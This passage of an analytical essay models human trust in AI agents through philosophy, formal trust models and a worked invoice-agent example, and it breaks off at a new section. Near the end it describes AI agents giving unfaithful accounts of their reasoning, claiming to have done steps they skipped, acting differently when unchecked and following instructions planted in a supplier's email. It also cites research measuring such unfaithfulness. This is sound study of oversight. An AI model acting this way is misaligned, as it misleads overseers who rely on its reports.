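# Modelling trust in artificial agents: practical reasoning, social interaction, planning and uncertainty

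## What it means to trust an artificial agent

To trust an artificial agent is to expect it to do a certain thing and to accept the harm that follows if it does not. The agent may be an autopilot, a program that scores loan applications, or a language-model agent, a system in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Engineers and psychologists began studying such trust in the 1970s, focusing on industrial automation. Philosophers and computer scientists took up the subject later, and the groups still use the word "trust" differently.

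People need trust because they cannot always look after what they value themselves. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 essay to which much of the later philosophy responds, gives the example of her stamp collection, which she cannot guard at all times and must sometimes leave in someone else's custody. People hand things over to machines in a similar way, and they can trust them too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes both problems. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit the machines might have brought.

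Suppose a small firm has a language-model agent pay its supplier invoices. A successful run saves the firm 40 dollars of staff time, while an undetected wrong payment costs it 400 dollars. A staff member can check the agent's work at a cost of 5 dollars per check. The owner has to decide what to leave to the agent and how often to have its work checked.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The statement "I trust the agent" is incomplete because it leaves out what the agent is trusted to do. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the full form as x trusts y to do z, where x is the trustor, y is the trustee and z is a task. Its example is a patient who trusts a physician with prescriptions but not with car repairs. People tend to leave out the task when they talk about trusting software. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) illustrates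 why this is a mistake by quoting the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is sure his word processor will handle a simple document and just as sure it will crash on a long one. The firm's owner might likewise trust the agent to copy an amount correctly but not to spot a forged invoice.

Trust is an attitude held by the trustor. Trustworthiness is the trustee's property of deserving trust for the task in question. Reliance is acting as if the trustee will perform the task, whatever one's attitude to the trustee. Delegation is a form of reliance in which someone gives one of their own goals or actions to another agent to carry out. Ordinary speech and a fair amount of research conflate the four, although they can occur separately.

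Take trust without reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, and then, as Lee and See note, have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Reliance without trust is what happens on a shaky bridge with a tiger behind you, to borrow an example from Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*. There is some experimental evidence of it with machines too. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, then revised their judgements about as much on advice from either. (Whether a revised judgement shows reliance or just persuasion is a fair question, and the review raises it.)

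A trustor who lacks information can trust someone who is not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years with no medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and would have stopped had they known. When nobody trusts a trustworthy person, the reason is often prejudice about who that person is. Psychologists use "trustworthiness" differently, to mean how deserving of trust the trustee appears to the trustor. An engineer can therefore improve a system without changing its trustworthiness in this sense.

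Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. According to Everett and colleagues, this is among the most-cited definitions in work on AI. The main alternative in psychology defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See resist that definition because trust is not the only influence on intentions and behaviour. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, with other factors also having an influence at each step. For example, operators' workload and their confidence in doing the job by hand both affect whether they use the machine. Someone who defines trust as the intention or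 the behaviour will therefore mistake effects of workload for effects of trust.

The same review supplies terms for how well a person's trust matches the machine they are trusting. On a graph of trust against the machine's capability, trust on the diagonal is calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness for the task. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to use the machine where they should not, and below it is undertrust, which leads them to leave a capable machine unused. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a word philosophers reserve for something stronger.) Comparing trust and capability this way assumes that an attitude and a capability fit on one scale, which becomes a real difficulty when anyone tries to measure them.

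Trust also needs to be more than right on average. It has poor resolution when large differences in capability barely change it. It has low functional specificity when it attaches to the whole system instead of the part at work, as when the owner trusts the agent equally with a regular supplier's monthly bill and a first invoice from an unknown company. It has low temporal specificity when it follows only long-term changes, so that the owner trusts the agent just as much the morning after an update has altered it. Researchers have not settled on one standard for judging trust, and a review by Jonker, Tielman and colleagues found no single definition of "appropriate trust" in AI.

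### Contracts and warranted trust

Calibration concerns how much trust there is. Jacovi and Miller ask two further questions, what the trust is about and where it came from.

On one account, trust in AI is always trust that some contract will hold. A contract here is any behaviour the user counts on, stated or unstated, such as giving correct answers, not discriminating by race or not leaking private data. Whether a user can trust a model to be correct depends on more than its overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about loan applicants and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. It seems that nobody could trust it to be correct. But if an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, a loan officer can trust it on the first group. Its accuracy has not changed, but the officer can now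 tell which answers are likely to be right.

A model M is trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of keeping C. A person H trusts M with respect to C if H believes M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. Trust therefore requires H to see a risk, meaning an outcome that H considers both undesirable and possible. If H sees no risk, H is predicting M's behaviour rather than trusting M.

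H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This means that changing M's ability to keep the contract would change H's trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted. For example, a user who trusts a prediction system because its interface looks polished has unwarranted trust, since that trust would stay the same if the model became much worse and the interface didn't change. This is true even though good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a well-funded project can afford both.

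Jacovi and Miller remark that some writers call warranted trust "calibrated", and this blurs a useful difference. Suppose the invoice agent is very good and the owner trusts it highly because its dashboard shows a row of green ticks. The owner's trust is calibrated because its level matches the agent's quality, but it is unwarranted because it would stay high if the agent got worse. A second owner, whose trust rises and falls with the agent's performance but is always somewhat too high, has warranted trust that is also overtrust. The second owner is probably safer in the long run, even though the first currently has the level right.

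The word "capable" is a weak spot in the account. Jacovi and Miller argue that a machine, unlike a person, has no real intent, so only its capabilities matter. This is reasonable for a classifier that maps an input to a label, but a language-model agent chooses its own steps. It may be able to match every invoice to an order and still skip the matching when the order file is slow to open. Whether such an agent deserves trust therefore depends on how it will behave as well as on its capabilities.

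### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting an artificial agent. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) traces this objection to theories in which trust depends on the trustee's motives. In Baier's theory, the trustor counts on the trustee's goodwill. The philosopher Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trustor expects the trustee to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them.

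Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turns these ideas into an argument against trust in AI. Premise by premise it goes like this:

1. Trust is more than reliance. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him. If he lapsed he would disappoint them, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him.
2. What turns reliance into trust is a belief about the trustee's motive. On the affective account the trustor expects goodwill. On the normative account the trustor expects the trustee to honour a commitment, and to be a proper target of blame for breaking it.
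3. A machine has no goodwill. It feels nothing, so nothing matters to it, and somebody's counting on it cannot move it.
4. A machine cannot bear moral responsibility, so it can neither hold a commitment of the relevant kind nor deserve blame.
5. A machine therefore fits only the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. By the first premise, that is reliance under another name.

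On this view, people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Zanotti and colleagues explain that this does not make AI untrustworthy, because neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, just as colour words don't apply to numbers. Ryan accepts that people do trust machines but calls that trust misplaced, so the dispute is over whether trust is an appropriate attitude towards machines, not whether it exists.

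Critics attack premises 3 and 4 less than one might expect. Ryan restricts his argument to narrow AI, built for specific or limited tasks, and today's language-model agents fit that description badly. However, a wide range of skills does not by itself give an agent feelings or responsibility, so the premises may well hold for these agents too. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

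Viehoff describes possible replacements for it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes that trusting something means relying on it with an unquestioning attitude, as when a climber has stopped asking whether a rope will hold. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues similarly propose that trust begins when a person plans to rely on a system without gathering further information about its abilities. On Philip Nickel's more demanding account, a person who trusts a diagnostic system, for instance, gives it discretion over something of value and expects it to serve its purpose as it ought, while any blame for failure goes to the designer.

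These accounts classify familiar cases differently. The citizens of Königsberg supposedly timed parts of their day by Immanuel Kant's punctual walk, and since Baier, philosophers have used them as the standard example of reliance without trust. On Nguyen's account, they trusted Kant once they stopped checking. The accounts also differ on the invoice firm. If trust means not monitoring, an owner who pays for a check on every payment does not trust the agent, however sure of it she feels. On Lee and See's definition, checking is a behaviour separate from trust, so she may trust the agent and still check it, perhaps because her accountant insists.

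Viehoff argues that betrayal, which was supposed to distinguish trust from reliance, is too strong a criterion even for trust between people. A lecturer whose student misses an online office hour feels annoyed, hardly betrayed, and a violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert feels something worse than disappointment. He suggests that failures of trust share a sudden reversal of a settled expectation, which machines can certainly cause. But surprise seems insufficient to distinguish trust from reliance, since the sexist employer's staff would also be surprised by a lapse.

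Viehoff compares the two camps on how well they separate trust from reliance, explain cooperation, make sense of people's emotions and account for distrust, and finds no clear winner. He then asks which concept of trust would be more useful to have, and raises a point that the other side had mostly missed. If trust does not apply to machines, neither does distrust, so a person facing a system that a large company has more or less forced on them could only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks that being able to distrust such systems, with the suspicion and resentment this involves, matters more than the risk that talk of trustworthy AI will win some people over too easily. He admits that this is partly an empirical bet. A defender of Ryan could also reply that, on Ryan's view, people can still trust the people and companies behind a system. Users of eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the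 firm, and presumably they can distrust the firm too.

Another objection is that Jones's theory assumes its conclusion. In a later formulation, Jones counts someone as trustworthy if they are competent and respond directly to the fact that another person is counting on them. The second condition is included because a competent human can decline to use their competence. A good driver, for example, may not feel like driving you. According to the objection, machines have no such reluctance to overcome, so the condition is unnecessary for them, yet it is then used to exclude them. Without it, trustworthiness is reliable competence, which means performing well and continuing to perform well when conditions change. One can then ask whether a taxi driver is trustworthy without knowing if the driver is a person or a computer. Post offices would also count as trustworthy, although they follow rules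 and do not respond to each customer's hopes.

The charge of circularity is too strong. A definition drawn from human cases is not circular merely because it leaves machines out, and the sexist employer gives Jones an independent reason for her clause. He is reliably competent at treating his staff decently, but something needed for trust is still missing. The reply also assumes that machines never hold back a competence they have. The same assumption caused the problem with "capable" above, and it fits an agent that chooses its own steps no better here. If the clause is meant to cover the difference between being able and being willing, a definition of trust in machines may also need some version of it, though that version need not mention feelings.

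"Reliable competence" also faces a dilemma posed by Purves, Sturm and Madock in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full agents, so that talk of trustworthy AI makes no sense, or reduce it to mere reliability, which hammers also have, so that the word adds nothing. They propose treating an AI system as part of an institution and requiring it to be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of the setting, and give public evidence of both. They limit this account to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, such as a loan. An agent that pays invoices seems to fall outside that limit, so the dilemma remains for the firm. Zanotti and colleagues instead treat trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a shared core, and tie trust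 in AI to the ethical choices that go into a system's design and use.

Whether trust requires more than reliability affects who gets blamed when an artificial agent fails. Ryan worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility, so that a car company could dismiss a crash because the vehicle decided for itself. The worry is reasonable, but trust and blame are less closely linked than he suggests. In Nickel's account, people trust the system and blame the designer, and Viehoff cites a finding that people who think AI can be assessed for trustworthiness are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. The question also affects what evidence would show that an agent deserves trust. If only reliability matters, a record of its failures under realistic conditions is enough. If motives or something like them also matter, a clean record doesn't show how the agent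 would behave without sanctions, just as the employer's record didn't.

Everett and colleagues report a study in which talk of trusting an AI sounded natural to participants, while talk of trusting the moon or a number did not. Philosophers may be right that these people are making a mistake, but they have the attitude and act on it either way, and money and sometimes lives depend on it. Most psychological research on automation needs only the thin sense of trust, an expectation held at one's own risk. Someone convinced by Ryan could replace "trust" with "expectation" throughout that research without losing any of the results.

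### Four elements of trust

In that thin sense, the owner's trust in the invoice agent has four parts that can go right or wrong separately. The first is practical reasoning, in which she decides what to hand over based on her goals and her beliefs about what the agent can and will do. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory builds trust out of such beliefs. The second is social interaction, because the owner adjusts to how the agent behaves, and the agent may behave differently depending on who instructs it and whether anyone checks. The third is planning, because she asks for the invoices to be paid and the agent chooses the steps, including some she would not have thought to forbid. The fourth is uncertainty. Durante (2010) observes in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* that trust needs some information by which to judge the other party, but less than full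 information, since certainty would remove the risk. The owner has seen some payments go through correctly and must decide whether checking the next one is worth 5 dollars.

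## Practical reasoning: beliefs about what the agent can do and will do

The owner of the invoice firm uses practical reasoning to decide whether to hand over the supplier payments to the agent. The agent also uses practical reasoning, or at least something that works like it, to decide how to pay the suppliers. To decide well, the owner needs accurate beliefs about what the agent will decide.

### Seven beliefs

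The best-known account of those beliefs comes from two Italian cognitive scientists. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as the state of mind of an agent x who has a goal g and counts on another agent y to bring g about by an action α. Only something with goals and beliefs can be in this state, although y need not have either. They list seven beliefs that make it up. For the owner they would come out like this:

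1. Competence: the agent is able to produce correct payments.
2. Disposition: it will actually produce them.
3. Dependence: she needs the agent for this, or is at least better off using it.
4. Fulfilment: the suppliers will receive the right amounts, thanks to the agent.
5. Willingness: the agent has decided to make the payments and intends to.
6. Persistence: it will stick to that intention, with no serious conflict that might change its mind.
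7. Self-confidence: the agent knows that it can do the job. (It is difficult, they remark, to trust someone who does not trust himself.)

These beliefs differ in kind. Disposition is the general belief that y will act. When y has a mind, this means believing that y is willing and persistent. Dependence concerns the owner's position. If a retired bookkeeper offered to do the invoices for free, the owner might have no reason to use the agent, even if it was as able and willing as before. An expectation of fulfilment doesn't require a trustee, since someone can expect a thing to happen without knowing what will cause it.

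Castelfranchi and Falcone also separate internal trust, which concerns the agent's abilities and motives, from external trust, which concerns circumstances such as whether the bank's payment system is running. Each kind can partly make up for a lack of the other. The owner needs less trust in the agent if the bank blocks payments above an agreed limit, and she can accept messier files if the agent is very good.

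### From beliefs to a number

Castelfranchi and Falcone turn part of the list into a formula. In simplified notation it is

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor is the strength of x's belief on that point, between 0 and 1. Opportunity, which was not among the seven beliefs, covers external conditions. The product omits three of the seven: dependence, which matters to the decision rather than to the degree of trust; fulfilment, which is roughly what the product estimates; and self-confidence.

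Suppose the owner is 98 per cent sure that the files and the bank connection will work for a given invoice, and 97 per cent sure that the agent can handle it. She is 99 per cent sure that the agent will set out to follow the payment procedure, and 97 per cent sure that it will follow it to the end. The product is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.913, so she expects a failure in about one invoice in eleven, even though none of her individual doubts exceeds three per cent.

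Whether 0.913 is enough depends on the alternatives. A correct payment saves 40 dollars, an undetected wrong one costs 400, and a check costs 5. Assume for now that a check catches every error at no further cost, so that a caught error leaves the firm where it would have been without the agent, minus the 5 dollars. Writing p for the probability of success:

| Option | Expected gain per invoice | With p at about 0.913 |
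|---|---|---|
| Do not delegate | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate without a check | 40p − 400(1 − p) | about $1.70 |
| Delegate and check | 40p − 5 | about $31.50 |

Delegating without a check is better than not delegating when 440p > 400, or when p is above about 0.909. The owner's p is just above this threshold. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if the expected loss from errors, 400(1 − p), is less than the 5 dollars a check costs. This requires p above 0.9875, and hers is well below that. Asking her only whether she trusts the agent would therefore not reveal that she trusts it enough to delegate but not nearly enough to stop checking its work.

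The table also shows that the 0.909 threshold matters only if nobody can check the agent's work. With checks available, delegating is worthwhile once 40p exceeds 5, which means a success rate above 12.5 per cent. An agent that fails most of the time can therefore be worth using if the checks are cheap and reliable. This takes very little trust in the agent but a good deal of trust in the checker. If the staff member catches only four errors in five, checking stops being worthwhile at a slightly lower success rate, about 0.984, and the checked agent is worth about 7 dollars less per invoice.

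Reaching 0.9875 would take four factors of about 0.997 each, and people are poor at telling 0.97 from 0.997 by introspection. Small changes matter even at the lower threshold. If the owner's figure for persistence drops from 0.97 to 0.96, the product falls to 0.903 and unchecked delegation loses money. Her figures are guesses until she can replace them with a record of past payments.

Castelfranchi and Falcone do not think a sum of this kind settles the decision. In their model, an agent can also have a limit on acceptable damage, above which it refuses however unlikely the loss and however large the gain. An owner might apply such a limit to any payment large enough to bankrupt the firm. A small enough probability can outweigh any finite loss, so the limit is stricter than counting ruin as an enormous loss, which is how an economist would probably try to get the same result.

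### Marsh's cooperation threshold

Six years earlier, Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), gave artificial agents a rule for when to trust one another. Marsh was unusually open about where his formulas fail, and he preferred being obviously wrong to being imprecise.

Trust in the thesis runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1 because blind trust involves no consideration of the other party and so, in his view, is not trust. Agent x has a general level of trust in y, written T, which it estimates from past situations like the present one. An optimist takes the highest remembered value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average. Trust in the particular situation is then

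situational trust = utility × importance × T

and x cooperates if this exceeds

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + T) × importance

In a situation with utility 0.8, importance 0.9, risk 0.5 and competence 0.8, suppose an agent's past trust values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A realist uses their average, 0.7, which gives a situational trust of 0.504. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the realist cooperates. A pessimist uses the lowest value, 0.4, which gives a situational trust of 0.288. This is below the threshold of 0.375, so the pessimist refuses. The same history can therefore lead to opposite decisions, which is a fair picture of how people differ.

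Marsh flags several faults:

- Two negatives make a positive. If x distrusts y at −0.5 and the situation has a utility of −0.5, situational trust comes out positive. He calls this Machiavellian, and elsewhere tries reading it as trust that y will *not* carry out the harmful task.
- With an importance of zero, situational trust and the threshold are both zero. Marsh says the agent will then always cooperate. By his own rule it shouldn't, because zero does not exceed zero.
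- If competence and T cancel out, the threshold is infinite. If T is negative enough to make their sum negative, the threshold is negative too. With risk at its maximum of 1, competence at 0.2 and T at −0.7, the threshold is −2 (taking importance as 1). Even at a utility of 0.5, situational trust is −0.35, which is higher. So x cooperates with someone it distrusts and thinks incompetent, at the greatest possible risk. Marsh calls results of this kind "clearly nonsensical" and suggests taking T out of the threshold again.

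Another problem is that importance multiplies both sides of the comparison. It cancels whenever it is above zero, so the decision is the same for a trivial errand as for a vital one, unless importance also enters the estimate of competence, as it does for a stranger. Marsh wanted importance to affect the decision, and he saw that it could do so in either direction, because an important job calls for a more trusted partner but also has to get done by somebody. He offers another threshold for urgent jobs, with importance in the denominator. Since importance is never above 1, this raises the threshold for urgent jobs when it should lower it, a result he calls paradoxical.

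Castelfranchi and Falcone avoid the problem with signs by keeping every factor in their product between 0 and 1. They also keep trust separate from what is at stake, whereas Marsh multiplies the two. The separation seems right, since the owner should not trust the agent more just because an invoice matters more to her.

### Trust as a logical formula

Logicians at first left out the theory's numbers and tried to define its terms well enough for a program to reason with them. They started from belief-desire-intention logic, a family of formal languages for describing agents that act on what they believe, want and intend.

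Herzig, Lorini and colleagues use a four-part version of the definition in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*. Agent i trusts agent j to do α in order to achieve φ if i has the goal φ and believes that j is capable of doing α, has the power to achieve φ by doing α, and intends to do α. Capability and power are easy to confuse. The invoice agent is capable of sending a payment if nothing prevents it from executing the command. It has the power to settle the bill only if sending the payment would settle it, which it won't if the account number on file is out of date.

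Each part is then translated into the logic, whose basic expressions include "after j does α, φ holds" and "j prefers that φ". Power means that φ holds after j does α. j is capable of doing α if it is false that a contradiction holds after j does α, because only an impossible action could be followed by a contradiction. Intention means that j prefers to do α now. Having a goal means preferring futures in which φ is eventually true.

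Herzig and colleagues call this occurrent trust, because it concerns one action here and now. The owner's attitude to her agent over a year is closer to what they call dispositional trust. She may have no invoice to pay today, but she expects to have some, and she believes that whenever certain conditions hold, the agent will be able and willing to pay them. The conditions for willingness are the hardest to state. The agent might act because it believes she wants the payment made, because it believes it is obliged to, or because it expects a reward, and no single reason is necessary. Herzig and colleagues also warn that if i knows that j has mistaken i's goal for its opposite, i should not trust j to act, however willing j generally is. This warning applies well to software that follows written instructions.

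In *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, Hübner, Lorini and colleagues implement occurrent trust in a working program. Under the axioms of their version of the logic, an agent is going to do α if and only if it can do α and prefers to. Capability and intention together are therefore equivalent to action, so the definition of occurrent trust reduces to i having a goal and believing that j is going to act and that the action will achieve it. This simpler definition leaves out whether j's intention persists. An intention has no time to change within a single step, but paying an invoice takes many steps, and an agent that intends at the start to match the invoice to an order may not do so at the end.

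Hübner and colleagues tested the program in a simulated market for art appraisals. Each agent values paintings for clients, lacks expertise in paintings from some periods, and buys opinions from other agents, which may lie. They ran four versions of their agent: one used the full definition, one considered only whether partners had the power to give good opinions, one considered only whether they would respond, and one trusted everybody. The other players were four honest agents, one cheat and two "lazy" agents that claimed expertise and then never delivered. Averaged over ten runs, the version using the full definition earned the most. The version that considered only power kept asking the lazy agents about as often as the honest ones.

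The result supports separating "can" from "will" in a market containing agents built to differ in whether they could act and whether they would. It is weaker evidence for modelling minds, because the program used only the share of past requests a partner had answered, with a cut-off at 90 per cent, to estimate whether the partner would act. It did not represent what a lazy agent wanted.

### What a machine can check

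*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends a standard language for probabilistic statements, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually finishes the task", with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and trust. A's competence trust in B depends on the best chance of success under any intention B could adopt, while disposition trust depends on the worst chance under any intention B might actually adopt. Both are weighted by A's beliefs about the situation.

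Their running example is a small trust game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he turns their combined 15 dollars into 40, and can then share it equally or keep it all. Alice thinks it equally likely that Bob is an "investor", who shares if he is confident enough about her, or an "opportunist", who keeps everything. Her competence trust that he will share is 1, since nothing prevents him, and her disposition trust is 1/2. Her plain belief that he will share is 3/8, because she expects even an investor to share with probability 3/4.

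Oddly, Alice's trust in Bob's willingness is higher than her belief that he will do it. The disposition operator takes Bob's possible intentions from the model, in which an investor in his position is certain to share, while her belief depends on her own inaccurate picture of him. Huang and colleagues note that agent B's intentions are generally hidden from agent A, and sketch an alternative that uses A's expectations instead. Both figures would then presumably be 3/8. If trust is an attitude of the trustor, the alternative is the better definition.

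The logic is meant for model checking, in which a program decides whether a given formula holds in a described system. Huang and colleagues prove that no program can do this correctly for every system and every formula, even when the formulas concern only one agent's beliefs. Beliefs depend on everything an agent has observed so far, and there is no limit to the histories a program might have to consider.

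Restricted versions are manageable, on the assumption that an agent's mental state fixes its action:

- If formulas look only a limited number of steps ahead, and beliefs about beliefs go only to a fixed depth, a program can decide them in exponential time.
- If formulas concern one agent's beliefs and trust without nesting, and meet some further conditions, the problem is what computer scientists call PSPACE-complete: the memory needed grows moderately, but the running time may still explode.
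- Formulas of one narrow pattern, roughly "whenever this is true, A will probably come to be certain of it", take polynomial time, which usually means fast enough to use.

Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in a shorter paper also called *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, kept to a single agent's point of view from the start and left out nested beliefs. This omission matters for the invoice firm because the owner should worry about an agent that behaves differently when nobody checks, and whether the agent expects her to stop checking is a question about one party's belief about the other. The larger obstacle is that somebody must first write down the agent's possible goals and intentions. A program can then check this description thoroughly, but the result applies to the agent only as far as the description fits.

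### Whether trust adds anything to probability

If the owner decides by comparing 0.913 with a threshold, beliefs and intentions may add nothing to the explanation. The economist Oliver Williamson raised this objection against sociologists who used "trust" to explain commerce. He argued that people in business weigh expected gains against expected losses, and that "reference to trust adds nothing" to that description. He also thought that using the word did some harm, because describing calculation in friendly language deceives only the naive. He held that trust proper, if it exists, belongs to relationships between family, friends and lovers.

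Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that if trust were only subjective probability, Williamson would be right and the word should be dropped. They reply that the probability must be based on something. In their example, an anxious father whose daughter is going to walk home with a boy from his son's school asks his son what the boy is like rather than how probable it is that the boy will attack her. Unlike a bare probability, a theory of trust explains why the boy's character is relevant to the risk and the colour of his car isn't.

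They also argue that equal odds with different causes call for different remedies. Two invoice agents could each have odds of about 0.913, the product of four factors. The first agent's opportunity is 0.941 because the bank connection sometimes fails halfway through a payment, and its other three factors are 0.99 each. The second agent's persistence is 0.941 because it stops matching invoices to orders towards the end of a long batch, and its other factors are also 0.99 each. The first owner should repair the connection, and the second should send shorter batches or have the payment software refuse any invoice without a matching order.

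Their other claim, that people may delegate in one case and refuse in the other at the same overall odds, is weaker. It is psychologically plausible, since someone may back a trusted friend in a difficult task but not a doubtful one in an easy task. But the paper offers no experiment, and an owner who cares only about this month's money has no reason to treat the two agents differently until she can change something.

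A defender of Williamson could reasonably reply to the point about remedies that an economist can use more than one probability. The economist could identify the same repairs from the chance of failure when the bank connection works and the chance of failure in a long batch, without mentioning trust. I think the economist can therefore do without the word "trust" but still needs a theory of the trustee. They have to know which conditions to ask about, and a list that begins with opportunity, ability, intention and persistence is such a theory.

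The weakness is in reducing trust to a single number. Castelfranchi and Falcone's product has the same weakness once an owner discards the factors that were multiplied to get it.

### When the factors are not independent

Multiplying the factors is correct only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone simply assume. Their own discussion suggests that ability and opportunity are correlated, since they say that a trustor who believes in y's abilities also believes that y can spot opportunities and deal with outside problems. Persistence can also depend on opportunity, as when the invoice agent skips the matching because the order file is slow to open.

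Without assuming independence, the four figures give only a range for the agent's probability of success. If the failures never coincide, the probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.09, and the agent succeeds 91 per cent of the time. If they coincide as much as possible, it succeeds as often as its weakest factor allows, which is 97 per cent. The whole range lies between the owner's two thresholds, so she should still delegate and keep checking, but the value to her of an unchecked payment could be anything from 40 cents to almost 27 dollars. With other figures, the decision itself could be uncertain. Four factors of 0.95 give a range from 0.80 to 0.95, which includes the 0.909 threshold. If she multiplied them to get 0.815, she would decide not to delegate unchecked when the true probability might be high enough that she should.

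Hübner and colleagues use a logic of graded belief in which a set of beliefs is only as strong as its weakest member, which would give the owner 0.97. This is a sensible rule for ranking how firmly someone holds a set of beliefs. But an owner who read 0.97 as her chance of success would be assuming the most favourable case possible, in which all the agent's failures fall on the same few invoices.

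A simple repair is for her to ask the questions in order, assuming each time that the earlier answers were favourable. She first asks how likely the files and the bank connection are to work, then how likely the agent is to be able to handle the invoice if they do, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct result whether or not the factors are independent. However, she has to think about combinations, which is harder than rating four qualities separately.

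Rearranging the formula does not help if her beliefs share a source. Suppose she took all four figures from the same polished demonstration, and each is two percentage points too high. The true product is then about 0.84, and an unchecked payment loses the firm about 30 dollars on average.

An average can mislead her too. Suppose nine invoices in ten come from regular suppliers, and the agent gets 99 per cent of these right but only 22 per cent of those from new suppliers. The overall rate is again 0.913, so if she relied on it she would check everything. She should instead let the invoices from regular suppliers through and check those from new ones.

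### What a language model intends

Under the theory, the owner must believe that the agent intends to follow the procedure and will persist in it. She could ask an employee about this. A language-model agent will also answer such questions, and it often writes out a plan before it acts. If the written plan determined the agent's actions, she could learn most of what she needs by reading it.

Experiments give reason to doubt that the reasons a model states are the ones behind its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints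 into questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are dated. The models could also often answer the questions without writing anything down. On a long job that requires notes, an agent probably writes down more of what drives its actions. Still, a stated plan is sometimes poor evidence of what the agent will do. If the agent writes that it has matched an invoice to an order, the owner should check the log to see whether the agent opened the order file.

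The owner then needs a definition of "intends" that does not depend on what the model writes. Under the conditional definition from Herzig and colleagues, the agent has the intention, for the owner's purposes, if it carries out the matching whenever it is able to and the relevant conditions hold, including on days when the file is slow or nobody is checking. This definition does not cover what goes on inside the model, and a philosopher might object that it describes a habit rather than an intention, but the owner can check whether the agent meets it.

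Persistence is harder to attribute to a language-model agent. A person who persists keeps one intention over time, but the agent may start each run afresh, and because models usually pick their words with some randomness, it may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions. Within a run it can lose track of an early instruction, or follow a different one in a supplier's email. Between runs the vendor may replace the model. A separate figure for intention therefore probably doesn't mean much here. The owner could multiply her 0.99 and 0.97 into a single figure of 0.96 for "does it, given that it can". The result of her calculation would be the same, though she would still want to know which kind of lapse she was dealing with.

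Language models may also have to judge whether someone else deserves trust. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave four models a summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and a series of invented conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. The models had to identify each person's goals, assess willingness, competence and safety, and judge the level of trust. The first author answered the same questions, and the models were scored from 0 to 3 on how well they agreed with those answers. On the first conversation, all four models scored 3 for goals, and GPT-4o scored 3 on everything except willingness. On a later one, in which the student had missed a second deadline, agreement was less consistent, and one model scored only 1 for the level of trust. GPT-4o also reported advice that the professor had never given.

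This pilot study used one person's answers as the standard, and the models were given the theory. The results suggest that the models could apply a checklist to a conversation reasonably well. The study cannot show whether they predict who will keep their word, because the characters are fictional and there was no outcome to predict.

In a second part of the study, the models played a new professor trying to win a student's trust. GPT-4o proposed a warm reply stressing shared interests to show willingness, an account of the professor's publications to show competence, and reassurance about the admissions process to convey safety. A model that can list the signs of willingness can also produce them, so if the invoice agent assures the owner that it will match every payment to an order, she should barely raise her estimate of the agent's intention to do so.

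## Social interaction: trust between parties who respond to each other

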